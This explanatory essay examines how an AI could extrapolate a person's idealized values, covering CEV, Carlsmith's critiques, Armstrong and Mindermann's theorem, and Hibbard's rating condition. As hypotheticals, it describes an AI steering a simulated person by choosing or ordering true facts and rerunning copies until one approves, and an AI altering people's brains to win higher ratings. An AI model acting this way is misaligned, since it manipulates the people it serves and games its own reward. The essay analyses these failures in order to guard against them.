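The AI must still decide which version of Fred to ask. The actual Fred has no opinion about most of the enhancements the AI might consider. An extrapolated Fred might have opinions about all of them, but the AI has to choose a method of extrapolation before it can consult him.

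Yudkowsky acknowledged that "One cannot bootstrap from a vacuum." He wanted programmers to write a starting method good enough to answer very complex questions. The AI would use it to find out what method people would prefer and could then replace the first method with that one. This resembles a country amending its constitution under the constitution's own rules. The process could settle on a method that, when used to choose a method, leads back to itself, so nobody would need to keep adding judges.

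A method can meet its own standards without being good. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith pointed out in 2021 that people can easily come to approve of a procedure because it changed them. If a procedure turns someone into a person who cares only about paperclips, that person has every reason to endorse it for showing them that paperclips matter. Yudkowsky also recognized that different starting methods might lead to different self-consistent results, but he was willing to accept any of them as long as people ended up in a nice place to live. That may be sensible for an engineer, but it requires judging which places are nice, and the different methods might lead to different judgements about that too.

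One could stop the regress earlier by giving the actual person the last word on method. Carlsmith raised several problems with this:

- **People are divided about methods too.** Someone may be torn between trusting their intuitions and trusting a simple theory. Asking them to settle it by the best method is like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on it using the best system.
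- **Wishes about wishes are still wishes.** Carlsmith imagined Harriet, who wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she did not want this. Most people would side with the second wish, but a subjectivist has to explain why it should win.
- **People can choose bad methods.** Someone might prefer a method that fixes their beliefs early and never exposes them to the facts. If their preference settles the matter, they cannot be mistaken about it.

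Adding more checking does not solve the last problem. Carlsmith considered defining a person's values as whatever ten copies of them would conclude after a thousand years, with another ten copies reviewing each step for a thousand years. He found no reason to stop there, since a hundred copies might catch a mistake that ten had missed. A practical project can stop when the answer seems good enough, but that standard is harder to apply to a definition of someone's values, because the definition is supposed to determine what the answer is.

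CEV's clause is useful because it excludes desires that Fred already rejects and lets a crude starting method improve. But it does not resolve the regress at the first step, where programmers choose a method that did not itself come from extrapolation.

### Approval at every small step

Perhaps Will cannot judge a vast enhancement because of its size. The operator could enlarge the copy's memory by a tiny amount, let the copy get used to it, and ask it whether to continue. Each version would face a change only slightly beyond its experience. Yudkowsky's measure of distance partly reflects this idea, since it takes into account whether an extrapolation proceeded by firm steps.

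But small losses add up. Suppose someone could measure how much of what originally mattered to Will a copy still cares about, and that each step preserves 99% of what the previous version had kept. After two steps, the copy retains 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%. After 100 steps, it retains 0.99^100, or about 37%. It has lost nearly two-thirds of what mattered to Will, even though it approved every step. The table gives the same calculation for other rates of loss.

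| Preserved at each step | After 10 steps | After 50 steps | After 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |

Nobody has such a measure, and real losses might not compound so steadily, since some values might return and others might never be at risk. But the calculation does show why unanimous approval offers so little protection. The version of Will that approves the last step has already changed, and it compares itself with its immediate predecessor, which had changed almost as much.

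The original Will could judge the total change instead. If he required every copy to retain at least 90% of what mattered to him, the process in the second row would stop after ten steps. That prevents the drift but brings back the regress, because the original would eventually have to judge a copy he does not understand.

A defender of stepwise approval can reply that growing up works the same way. A child does not reject their earlier values on any one birthday, but by thirty, little of what mattered to them at six may remain. Hardly anyone concludes that adults are corrupted children. The calculation measures what a person loses but not what they gain, and it gives losing a fear of the dark the same weight as losing a friend. If a figure of 37% were enough reason to reject an enhancement, it would probably be enough reason to reject growing up as well.

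This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a large change in values must be contamination, but it does less to show that an enhanced copy speaks for Will. We know what children grow into, and some of the authority for that change comes from outside the child. Yudkowsky observed that if an AI extrapolated only what is in an infant's mind, the infant might never become anything its parents would recognize as human. The expectation that infants will become human adults comes from their genes and their parents. He imagined that a future society might require a six-year-old to grow into an eighteen-year-old before deciding what to become next. No one has a comparable idea of what an adult with a vastly enlarged memory is supposed to grow into.

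Carlsmith's question about a dog is another reason not to rely on small steps. We can imagine improving Fido gradually until he became enormously intelligent, but it would be odd to let the resulting being decide whether Fido should be put down. Humans' enhanced descendants may be better representatives because of something about humans, such as their existing habit of reflecting on what to value. If so, the descendants' authority comes from that trait rather than from the smallness of the steps.

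Becoming an adult is also different from obeying one. The thirty-year-old does not have to live with the six-year-old. If they did live together, the adult would be right to insist on vegetables and bedtimes, but an adult who also made the child give up dinosaurs for wine and chamber music would be a bad guardian. The enhanced copy's relationship to the actual Will is similar to the adult's relationship to the child.

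### Approval afterwards

The operator could make the change and then ask the enhanced Will whether it was an improvement. This Will understands what the actual Will could not, and he may remember both points of view. But successful brainwashing would also produce approval. For example, a procedure that weakens Will's attachment to his friends may also weaken his regret at losing that attachment.

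Carlsmith gave examples in which it is hard to say whether brainwashing has occurred. In one, a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would do this to them thinks it would corrupt them, but after reading it they would think it had opened their eyes. In another, people who spend time in a machine that produces bliss come to regard this bliss as the highest good. The machine works through the same kind of reward as travel, food and love. Its users may have discovered how good the experience is, or they may have acquired an addiction they are happy with. Asking them will not show which, because they would say much the same in either case.

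Their approval is only weak evidence that an enhancement was legitimate, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose that half of all candidate enhancements are legitimate and half contaminate, and that people approve afterwards in 95% of the legitimate cases and 80% of the contaminated ones. An enhanced Will's approval then raises the probability that his enhancement was legitimate from 50% to only about 54%. If people approved equally often in both cases, the probability would stay at 50%.

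Disapproval is more informative than approval. With the same numbers, if the enhanced Will objects, the probability that the enhancement was legitimate falls to 20%. An operator could therefore use the enhanced person's verdict to catch bad procedures, without treating approval as enough to justify a procedure. But someone might also regret a legitimate enhancement because it showed them a painful truth.

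### Steering a person with true facts

The changes discussed so far alter the simulated mind. Bensinger worries that an AI could also steer Will without altering his mind, by choosing which true facts to show him. This is harder to guard against, because giving someone information looks like the safest enhancement.

Suppose a hundred equally important facts bear on whether Will should move to another country. Fifty favour going and fifty favour staying, but Will can take in only twenty before he decides. An AI steers him towards going by showing him twenty of the facts that favour it. Will then decides to go, though he believes nothing false and makes no mistake in reasoning from what he knows. The AI could have led him to the opposite answer just as easily by showing him twenty facts that favour staying.

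This trick would fail if Will had enough time or memory to take in all hundred facts, but the AI could still choose their order. If Will first learns how often his friends have lied to him, he may interpret their kindness as a sign of guilt. He may find the lies easy to forgive if he learns about the kindness first. Both versions of Will end up with the same facts but feel differently about their friends. Even ten facts can come in 3,628,800 orders. Psychologists have measured effects of order on real people's judgements.

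A real persuader usually gets one attempt, but an AI that runs a simulated Will can restart him, try a different selection or order of information, and keep the version that gives the desired answer. The more accurate the simulation, the more reliably a presentation that works on the copy will work on Will. The AI need not intend to deceive anyone. Under Pearson's wish, it looks for a future that leaves the copy without regret. If it may also vary how it describes each future, it could settle on a mediocre one because the description was excellent. Bensinger added that human biases do not come in neat, separate pieces, so the AI might be unable to tell whether it was informing Will or manipulating him.

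The simulated surroundings can steer a person too. One critic of CEV imagined a civilization that believes the planets govern human lives. Its researchers adjust their models to fit what they take to be common sense, so they build a simulated world in which this belief is true. They then let a simulated person live there for a very long time and grow wise. Nobody lies to the person or tampers with their mind, but they come to believe in astrology because they have learned the worldview of the people who built the simulation.

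### Proposed marks of education

If Will changes his mind about a matter of fact, the operator can check whether he is now right. An orator who persuades Will that two plus two is five has misled him, even if Will sincerely agrees. To judge a change in what Will values for its own sake, the operator has to look at how the change came about.

One proposed mark of education is that its effect depends on what it teaches. Carlsmith, who credited Carl Shulman for discussion of the idea, suggested that influence is suspect if it would have worked whatever its content. If an orator could have persuaded Will of anything, Will's belief in a particular claim is little evidence for it. But respectable attachments can fail this test. People who love their home town would generally have loved another if they had grown up there. The egoist novel could also pass, since it may persuade people because of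 what it contains.

Another approach is to compare influences on people's opinions with a way of changing minds that most people accept as fair. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) takes as its standard deliberative polls, a method developed by the political scientist James Fishkin. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them balanced briefing materials, and survey them again after they have discussed the issues in small groups and questioned competing experts. This standard is attractive because people can agree on it without agreeing on which way opinions should move.

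Hewitt and colleagues compared how opinions changed in four earlier polls with how they changed after people talked to an AI. They assigned 4,088 Americans to chat with one of six language models. Most discussed policy, while a control group discussed travel. Across 65 policy proposals, the average changes of opinion after the policy conversations tended to resemble those in the polls. The researchers found no evidence of this resemblance in the control group.

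The resemblance was only partial. Opinions became less spread out in the polls but slightly more spread out after the conversations with AI, a difference that the average shifts do not show. The increase after the AI conversations was not statistically significant relative to the control group. Hewitt and colleagues also cautioned that two processes can move opinions in the same direction by different means, and they did not want developers to use the benchmark as a target for training models.

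The standard also depends on the polls themselves being a good influence. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* explicitly assumes that opinions in deliberative polls change mainly through influences like new information, reflection and discussion. That seems reasonable for policy questions put to ordinary citizens. An operator could use parts of the method for a simulated Will, such as having people who disagree select the facts he sees. But no one has polled people with enlarged memories, so nobody knows what a normal change of opinion would look like for them.

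*Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (2025) proposes "co-reasoning" for AI advisors tailored to one user, in which the user takes part in both the deliberation and the decision. The advisor also confronts the user with mismatches between the values they state, the values they aspire to, and how they behave. This approach is meant to prevent "value hijacking" without simply agreeing with whatever the user already thinks.

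Co-reasoning would make the trick with the twenty facts harder, because Will could ask for the case against moving. It suits enhancements that add facts or time, since the actual Will can follow the discussion. He cannot contribute much to reasoning that requires a capacity he lacks. An advisor who knows him well could also still steer the conversation by choosing which mismatches to raise.

An operator can also test for steering by giving several fresh copies the same facts in different orders. If their answers vary widely, the order strongly affects them. If the answers agree, order is less of a worry, though the facts themselves may still be a slanted selection. The operator could also tell Will how the AI chose what to show him. A teacher can usually explain the choice of syllabus without losing the students' trust, but Will would probably reconsider if he learned that the AI had left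 out every reason for staying.

### Why several ideal selves may be available

These tests would be easier to apply if a person's values were written down somewhere. Carlsmith imagined Clippy, a robot whose programmers have entered "maximize paperclips" into a dedicated part of its design. Engineers can make Clippy as clever as they like and check that this entry hasn't changed. Human beliefs, values and habits of thought are tangled together, and most people have no such entry to check. According to the view Carlsmith was examining, the idealization itself produces the values that engineers would want to hold fixed.

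He illustrated the result with "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world consists of complex patterns of light moving among tiny mirrored machines. He says it is a little like happiness, though probably not conscious, and that he cannot explain the appeal to ordinary Joe. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe tells him would be a terrible mistake. Galaxy Joe may see something precious that ordinary Joe cannot, or he may have become an alien who happens to have started out as Joe.

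Carlsmith thought full information was the most promising way to single out one idealization as the right one, because a fully informed person has nothing left to learn about the world. But he doubted that it would produce just one idealized self. The order in which someone learns things may affect which values they end up with, even if they eventually learn everything. Information also leaves many conflicts unresolved. If present facts cannot tell someone how to weigh honesty against kindness, more facts may not help. The operator could also require empathy or a calm state of mind, but deciding that calm judgements are better than passionate ones is itself a value judgement. He concluded that many idealizations are available and that, unless they happen to converge, none is privileged.

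A 2022 article in the philosophy journal *Synthese* reached a similar conclusion using the example of Greenie, who is choosing a career. She wants health, friendship and intellectual stimulation, but most of all she wants to protect the environment. With full information and consistent values, she might become a conservationist, a marine biologist or a banker who invests in green technology. She might also become an eco-terrorist who finds the work meaningful and loves her comrades. A subjectivist cannot rule out terrorism just because it is wrong, since that would bring in a value that does not depend on Greenie's attitudes.

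The article presents this as a dilemma. If one ideal Greenie can appreciate all these lives, she may find several equally attractive and have no advice to give. If no single mind can appreciate them all, there are several ideal Greenies with incompatible advice. Removing the same woman's ignorance and inconsistency produced both the terrorist, who despises the conservationist's comfortable life, and the conservationist, who is horrified by the terrorist's violence.

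The article argues against choosing the ideal self who has changed least, for two reasons. There are many ways to measure the change, such as by how many values the person keeps, how strong they are, or how long the person has held them, and several selves may tie. More importantly, idealizing was meant to correct the actual person's mistakes, so resemblance to that person is a strange reason to choose a self. This argument assumes that each ideal self really is an improved Greenie. An operator who suspects contamination cannot assume this, and has a better reason to prefer small changes, since they leave less room for error.

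### Relying on overlap, or letting the person choose

A defender of value extrapolation can accept that a person has many possible ideal selves and look for what they have in common. Carlsmith thought it unlikely that many of his would devote their lives to eating bricks. If none of the plausible ones wants this, it would be a mistake for him, even if they disagree about all the largest questions. CEV applies the same approach across people when it acts only where their wishes agree. For one person, the overlap may be enough to rule out disasters and settle many ordinary questions.

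How much this helps depends on which selves the operator includes. Including the eco-terrorist shrinks the overlap between the Greenies, but the operator needs a reason to leave her out. Carlsmith also denied that agreement would be binding. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replied that the friend could refuse to follow such a self, even if every procedure produced one.

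A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thought that only people whose values are still unsettled have nothing to lose by betting that different procedures for extrapolating values will agree. The argument for betting is that if the procedures agree, ignoring them would be a mistake, and if they disagree, any outcome is as good as another. But someone with firm convictions could lose something they think worth fighting for by deferring to a procedure whose result is partly arbitrary. Such a person might do better with a cautious procedure that fills in the gaps in their values and protects the rest.

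The defender's other answer is to let the actual person choose among the ideal selves. The *Synthese* article first considers holding a vote among them, much like crazy88 and Muehlhauser's parliament. Its main objection to a vote is that Greenie might be unmoved by the result, because the selves who voted for the winning option may have had incompatible reasons, and she may share none of them. The article instead proposes a "trusteeship solution", in which Greenie should do what the ideal self she would choose to be, if she were aware of them all, would want her to do. She appoints this self as a trustee to use its own judgement on her behalf.

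The article defends giving the final decision to Greenie, even though she is the ignorant and inconsistent person whom idealization was supposed to improve. Every candidate is already fully informed and coherent, so she cannot choose one who is mistaken about the facts, and among equally good candidates the decision is up to her. She is also not free to change trustees whenever she likes. Once she has committed herself to the marine biologist's life, that commitment becomes part of the person to be idealized, and the banker may no longer be a candidate.

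According to the article, people do something similar in everyday life when they choose role models or turn down a powerful job because of who they would have to become to succeed in it. But these people can imagine the alternatives fairly well, whereas the proposal has Greenie survey all her ideal selves, which the article admits is impossible. The proposal can still define what she should do by what she would choose, but an operator who wanted to find out what that would be would have to describe the candidates to her. The description could steer her, as a description could steer Will, and she would not understand a candidate that resembled galaxy Joe. Choosing among ideal selves therefore works best when the person choosing can still understand them.

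Carlsmith's favourite advisor is of this kind. He sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience, can travel anywhere in space and time, and can see other people's lives as vividly as his own. The ghost is not much cleverer than he is and cannot redesign itself, and he trusts it more for that reason. He then imagines letting the ghost copy itself, build new minds and found a civilization. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to the ghosts, but his confidence fades as they become harder to understand. He comes to think that he would have to decide whether to follow them, because there may be no fact about his values for him to discover.

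## Formal results on separating values from reasoning

If an operator could improve a person's reasoning without changing their values at all, contamination would not arise, and nobody would need to approve the result. Yudkowsky, the commenter on crazy88 and Muehlhauser's article who suggested the remedy for the bleach drinker, hoped to do this by replacing only the person's beliefs.

In this procedure, belief substitution, the AI changes only the beliefs in a model of the person and runs the decision again. If the answer differs, the change in beliefs must be responsible. Unlike the enhancements that worried Rosati and Sobel, this doesn't require anyone to acquire empathy or remember many lives.

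Yudkowsky thought predicting decisions was straightforward in principle. He pointed to Solomonoff induction, an idealized prediction method that considers every computable explanation of the data and favours the shorter ones. He was much less sure about getting values out of the finished model. A rational agent needs a coherent set of goals, and he doubted that making a few corrections to an accurate model of a human and running it forward would produce one. Most of the formal work concerns whether the values can be separated from the rest of the model.

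### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning is a machine learning approach that tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. Researchers usually assume that the person acts optimally for their goals, apart from random mistakes. But people also make systematic mistakes, so a more realistic method has to infer both the person's values and their planner at once. The values are represented by a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The planner turns those values into choices and contains all the person's biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

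Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to separate their values from their reasoning. The result holds even if the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation and how the environment would respond, so more observation cannot help. They model a person who has finitely many possible actions and always acts the same way in the same situation, but note that the framework can also represent memory and apparent randomness.

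Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any values, some planner turns those values into that behaviour. The proof uses a planner that ignores the values it receives and always produces the observed behaviour. For example, a nurse's devoted care is consistent with her wanting her patients to suffer, if her planner makes her act kindly regardless of what she wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann showed that no policy, however cautious, does reasonably well whatever the person wants. They used a result by Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is the difference between the best score an AI could have achieved and the score it did achieve. Whatever the AI does, some possible reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret possible under any policy and any reward function. Without an assumption about how people plan, the AI cannot exclude that reward function. Armstrong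 and Mindermann compared their result to David Hume's claim that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without a further premise.

### Cake and salad

A small example shows why this matters for enhancement. Suppose someone picks cake over salad 80% of the time. A common model of imperfect choice gives the probability as

P(cake) = 1/(1 + exp(−bD)).

Here D is how much more the person values cake than salad, and b measures how well their choices track their values. When b is large and positive, they nearly always choose what they value more. When b is zero, they choose at random, and when b is negative, they tend to choose what they value less.

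An observer who knows the 80% can work out only the product bD, which is about 1.386. If b = 1, then D = 1.386 and the person likes cake. If b = −1, then D = −1.386, and the person prefers salad but tends to act against that preference. The person might also value the two equally, so that D = 0, and have a fixed habit of taking cake, represented by adding 1.386 to bD. Removing any habit and letting b increase without limit would make each of these people perfectly rational.

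| Explanation of the behaviour | b | D | Chance of cake now | Choice after perfecting the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes cake | 1 | 1.386 | 80% | Cake |
| Likes salad, acts against it | −1 | −1.386 | 80% | Salad |
| Has a habit of taking cake | 1 | 0 | 80% | Indifferent |

All three models predict the person's lunches equally well, but their predictions of what the person would want after enhancement are completely different. A simulation could therefore pass every accuracy test and still give the wrong answer once its reasoning is enhanced.

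Some of the uncertainty is harmless for this choice. If b = 2 and D = 0.693, the person still takes cake 80% of the time and still wants cake when perfectly rational. The problem is the uncertainty about sign, which watching more meals does not remove, because reversing the signs of b and every difference in value leaves the predictions for every meal unchanged.

The same arithmetic applies when an enhancement changes someone's answer. Suppose the operator enlarges the simulated eater's memory and the chance of choosing cake falls from 80% to 20%, so that bD goes from 1.386 to −1.386. Perhaps b stayed at 1 and the person's values reversed. Or perhaps the person preferred salad all along, and the larger memory raised b from −1 to 1 by helping them act on that preference. The choices would be the same either way, so we can't tell from them whether the enhancement changed the person's values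 or improved their judgement.

Almost everyone would reject a negative b as a description of a whole person, but it is less absurd for a particular weakness, such as that of a smoker who sincerely wants to quit and keeps lighting up. Asking the eater what they want doesn't settle the matter by itself, because their answer is also behaviour. An observer can use it only by assuming something about when people report their values honestly and accurately.

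### Why simplicity does not choose the right pair

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they use Occam's razor to prefer the simplest. The explanation that the nurse wants her patients to suffer looks needlessly complicated, so one might expect the razor to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it does not reliably do so. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, and constructed three absurd pairs of values and planner that always fit:

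- **No values.** The person does not care about anything, and their planner simply produces their behaviour.
- **Perfect satisfaction.** The person values doing exactly what they do in each situation and never makes a mistake.
- **Perfect failure.** The person values everything except what they do and always picks an option they value least.

On the assumption of perfect satisfaction, someone who drinks bleach wanted to drink it, so there is no error for an AI to correct.

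The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, any pair that fits the behaviour also specifies it, because running the planner on the values produces the behaviour. Second, a few more lines of code are enough to construct any of the absurd pairs from the behaviour. Each absurd pair therefore need be only slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits. A similar argument applies to reversing the signs. Given the correct values and planner, one can make the values negative and have the planner reverse them again before acting. This gives the same behaviour with opposite values and adds only a few symbols.

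Both results assume a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations like reversing a sign take only a short program. They need some such assumption because one could invent a language in which the right answer has the code "0" and every other answer has an enormously long code. What counts as short is a matter of judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered complexity measures that count running time. The pair with no values remains simple under these measures, and so do the other two if a planner may read the program that computes the values.

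They conjectured, but did not prove, that the right pair is much more complex than the absurd ones. They argued that the right pair has to specify the size of every human bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The right pair would have to reproduce such differences and classify them as errors. People also disagree about what counts as an error. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles. The participants disagreed about the rational answer, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

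Critics of the conjecture argue that people may behave as they do because they have values and try to act on them, in which case the shortest description of their behaviour might include those values. They also object that the same argument would imply that physicists can't infer physical laws from observation, because one can construct equally absurd pairs of laws and initial conditions that fit everything ever observed, yet physicists still infer laws.

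The comparison with physics fails when an AI has to act on what it infers about a person. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two physical theories always make the same predictions, either can be used. But if two accounts of a person predict the same behaviour, and the person likes cake according to one and salad according to the other, the AI cannot use either to decide what to serve. The result about reversed signs also does not depend on the conjecture, because even if the correct pair is the shortest of all, its opposite is nearly as short.

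Even if a program that gives the person the opposite values is nearly as short as the correct one, the small difference in length may still be useful. Under the usual conversion from program length to probability, each extra bit makes a program half as likely. If reversing the values takes ten extra bits, the opposite values start out about a thousand times less likely than the correct ones. But changing the programming language can alter program lengths by more than ten bits, so these odds depend partly on the choice of language, which has nothing to do with the person.

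### Looking inside the person

The theorem is about behaviour, but the operator of a simulation can also inspect how the simulation works. Armstrong and Mindermann used a poker game to show how this could help. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money, or she may be trying to seduce Bob by letting him win.

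Her decision fits both motives, but her reasoning could distinguish them. If she calls because she estimates from the cards that her chance of winning is above half, she seems to want the money. If she calls because she judges from Bob's confidence that she will probably lose, she seems to want him to win.

This works if the inspector knows what the parts of Alice's mind represent. A program might have a variable named "chance of winning", though the name could be misleading. Neurons have no names, so the operator needs a theory to tell which patterns in a simulated brain are desires and which are estimates. Access to the mechanism is still an advantage of a detailed simulation, because it rules out many explanations that fit the behaviour.

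### Assumptions about human error

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility of learning people's values. People guess each other's values all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they concern which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. A method of learning values needs some of them built in.

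The most common assumption is that people are noisily rational, meaning that b is positive and they are more likely to choose better options. This rules out the eater who prefers salad but acts against that preference. If the operator also rules out habits, only the eater who likes cake is left. The assumption works well for random slips but badly for mistakes that someone keeps making. For example, a man who puts off his tax return every day for a year will appear to want to file it late.

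Other researchers model particular mistakes. Evans and colleagues inferred people's preferences together with biases such as planning only a few steps ahead or overweighting immediate rewards. Another approach starts with a noisily rational planner and adapts it to data from someone who errs systematically. One can also treat many biases as a sensible use of limited mental resources. Armstrong and Mindermann thought this would be extremely difficult in practice. They added that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's, which they are certainly not.

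These assumptions can make inference possible, but they also determine what an enhancement will do. Suppose the eater takes cake when it is in front of them and salad when they order a day ahead. The perfected eater wants salad if the operator assumes that immediate temptation is an error, but cake if the operator assumes that people cannot judge food well until they see it. More data about lunches would not show which assumption is right. People usually settle such cases by considering the person's own opinion of their lapses, but this also assumes that the opinion is more trustworthy than the lapses.

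### Armstrong's preference synthesis

In 2019, Armstrong published a research agenda for supplying the missing assumptions. According to the show notes of the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), the AI does most of the work of inferring preferences, while humans give it the right assumptions, definitions and methods for learning and combining preferences.

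The agenda starts from partial preferences, the small comparisons people make in their minds. Someone who imagines eating a slice of cake and feels a moment of shame has made one, even if they then eat it. These comparisons are often incomplete or inconsistent with one another. The AI looks for them in how a person models hypothetical actions and events, including events that happen to other people. It then combines them into a single utility function, a consistent numerical ranking of outcomes. Preferences about preferences also count, so a wish to feel less shame can reduce the shame's influence.

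This approach has a good answer to the example of the nurse who supposedly wants her patients to suffer. If she imagines a patient recovering and judges that better than the alternative, her judgment counts as evidence that she values recovery, so the AI doesn't have to infer her values from her actions alone. The approach assumes that such mental comparisons are values, which is plausible, though people can deceive themselves about what they care about.

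Combining the preferences is a separate difficulty. Suppose the taste of the cake counts for 3 in its favour and shame counts for 2 against it, so the total favours cake by 1. If the person wishes they cared more about their health, and shame is partly a worry about health, the AI might double the weight of shame, and the total would favour salad by 1. If it increased the weight by only a quarter, cake would still win by 0.5. The person may have no opinion about how large the increase should be, in which case the AI would be choosing it for them.

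*Full toy model for preference learning* works through the procedure for a simple agent whose preferences are contradictory and underdefined. After doing this, its author thought there may be a cleaner way to combine partial preferences than the agenda's. If different ways of combining the same preferences lead to different values, the result partly reflects the method, not just the person. An operator could measure this by combining the preferences in several ways and checking which conclusions stay the same.

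### Inferring values from other values

Even an AI that understands a person's choices will see only a few of them. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in his bedroom. No record of his actions would reveal this, because he has never had occasion to show it. Yet he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. He argues that people can make such predictions because many human values are means to others, so anyone who knows the more basic values can work out the rest.

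His main example is Miriam, who gets a flu vaccine because she does not want the flu. He defines the value of an outcome to someone as its intrinsic value plus the difference they believe it makes to other things they value. Suppose that Miriam gives having the flu a value of −100 and avoiding it a value of 0, and that she sees no intrinsic value in vaccination. If she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%, its value to her is

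(−100 × 0.04) − (−100 × 0.10) = 6.

With belief substitution, an AI can replace the 4% in the formula with the true risk of flu after vaccination. If that risk is 1%, the vaccine's value rises to 9. If the vaccine is useless, its value falls to 0. Miriam still values the flu at −100 in both cases. Because the formula separates her basic values from her beliefs, her opinion of the vaccine can change without a change in her terminal values.

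De Font-Reaulx thinks the usual methods of inverse reinforcement learning miss this structure. An AI that watches Miriam get vaccinated may conclude that she finds being vaccinated rewarding in itself. It might then keep arranging vaccinations for her after the flu has disappeared. This would be a serious mistake in value extrapolation, because the AI would be protecting a means as if it were a terminal value.

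De Font-Reaulx's argument narrows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raised but does not avoid it. Inferring from Miriam's vaccination that she dislikes the flu requires assuming that she chooses suitable means to her ends. If she wanted the flu and consistently chose whatever would prevent it, she would also get vaccinated. De Font-Reaulx accepts that many different values can explain the same behaviour and proposes using prior information about the person to choose among them. If Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shelf, and the AI already knows that he hates anchovies, it can infer that he probably mistook them for tuna. People reason about one another this way, and it seems reasonable, but the AI still has to get the prior information from somewhere.

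The structure helps most with values that depend on something more basic. It helps less when two basic values conflict, or when an enhancement changes the intrinsic value a person gives to something. De Font-Reaulx also leaves open what an AI should do about values that rest on false beliefs. He describes a smoker who wrongly thinks smoking has negligible effects on health and would otherwise not smoke. The AI can work out what the smoker would want if they knew the truth, but that does not settle whether it should act on that preference or the smoker's current one.

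### The inner rational agent

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), by the economists Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden, questions whether there are always values to find behind a person's mistakes. Behavioural economists have shown that people's choices often depend on details like the order of options. Many of them treat this as error and try to work out what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly, which Infante and colleagues call preference purification. They argue that this treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts those preferences.

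Infante and colleagues think psychology gives little support to the idea that people would have consistent preferences if they reasoned without error. They discuss a cafeteria customer who chooses cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and something healthier when that is at the front. They then imagine a "SuperReasoner", who is like an ordinary human but has no limitations of attention, memory or self-control. The SuperReasoner's choice may still depend on which dish is at the front, because correct reasoning does not determine what a person finds appealing. If seeing the cake first makes it more attractive, the SuperReasoner may want it more for that reason, without making any mistake.

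In the earlier formula, the position of the dishes may change D but not b. Suppose D is 1.386 when the cake is in front and −1.386 when the salad is. Perfecting this person's reasoning would make them always choose whichever dish is in front. An operator who wanted them to choose the same dish regardless of position would have to add a preference the person does not have.

Infante and colleagues suggest that for some choices a person may have no underlying preference that stays the same in every setting. This is a deeper problem for belief substitution than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners, which shows that an observer cannot identify the right values from behaviour, even if right values exist.

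The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that economists can correct people's preferences without believing in an inner rational agent. The example of the bleach drinker supports him, because someone can be wrong about what is in the glass without having complete and consistent preferences. His argument strongly supports correcting particular errors, but it gives less support to an enhancement that makes every preference consistent.

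Another answer is to accept that some preferences are unsettled and rely on the rest. The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option is better for someone than another if, when both are available, they sometimes choose the first and never choose the second. If their choice reverses when the options are displayed differently, neither option counts as better. This approach doesn't assume a hidden agent, but it may leave many questions unanswered, and someone still has to exclude settings in which the person misunderstood the options.

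The person's own attitude to the inconsistency may also help an operator decide whether to remove it. One customer might be annoyed to learn that their choice of lunch depends on the layout of the counter, and want to settle on a rule. Another might not mind, since both lunches were nice. The operator has some reason to make the first customer more consistent, because that customer already wants to be, but the second customer has no such wish.

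### Hibbard's condition

An AI that can measure people's values could still get a good score by changing the people. In 2001, the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that an AI should learn to recognize happiness in faces and voices and use it as a reward. He later saw that such an AI might alter people so that they smiled more. His book *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015), first released in 2014, suggests a way to remove this incentive.

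He begins with an AI that has learned a model of the world, including its people. To score a possible future, the AI asks each modelled person in it to rate their recent experience from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. The flaw is that the AI's plans can change the people who do the rating. Suppose one plan gives Will an interesting life, which he would rate at 0.8, and another alters his brain so that he adores staring at a blank wall, which he would then rate at 1. The AI would choose the second plan because it scores higher.

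Hibbard requires that people as they are now rate the future. If today's Will gives the wall 0.1, altering him no longer improves the score, because the altered Will's rating doesn't count. Hibbard also fixes who does the rating, since otherwise the AI might raise the score by creating new people who are easy to please.

To get the ratings, the AI runs its model at two points in time. The present version of Will explores a short stretch of the future through images and sound, choosing where to look, and then rates it with a number. His responses may vary, so the AI averages over the likely ones. This implements Yudkowsky's wish to judge future experiences by present values.

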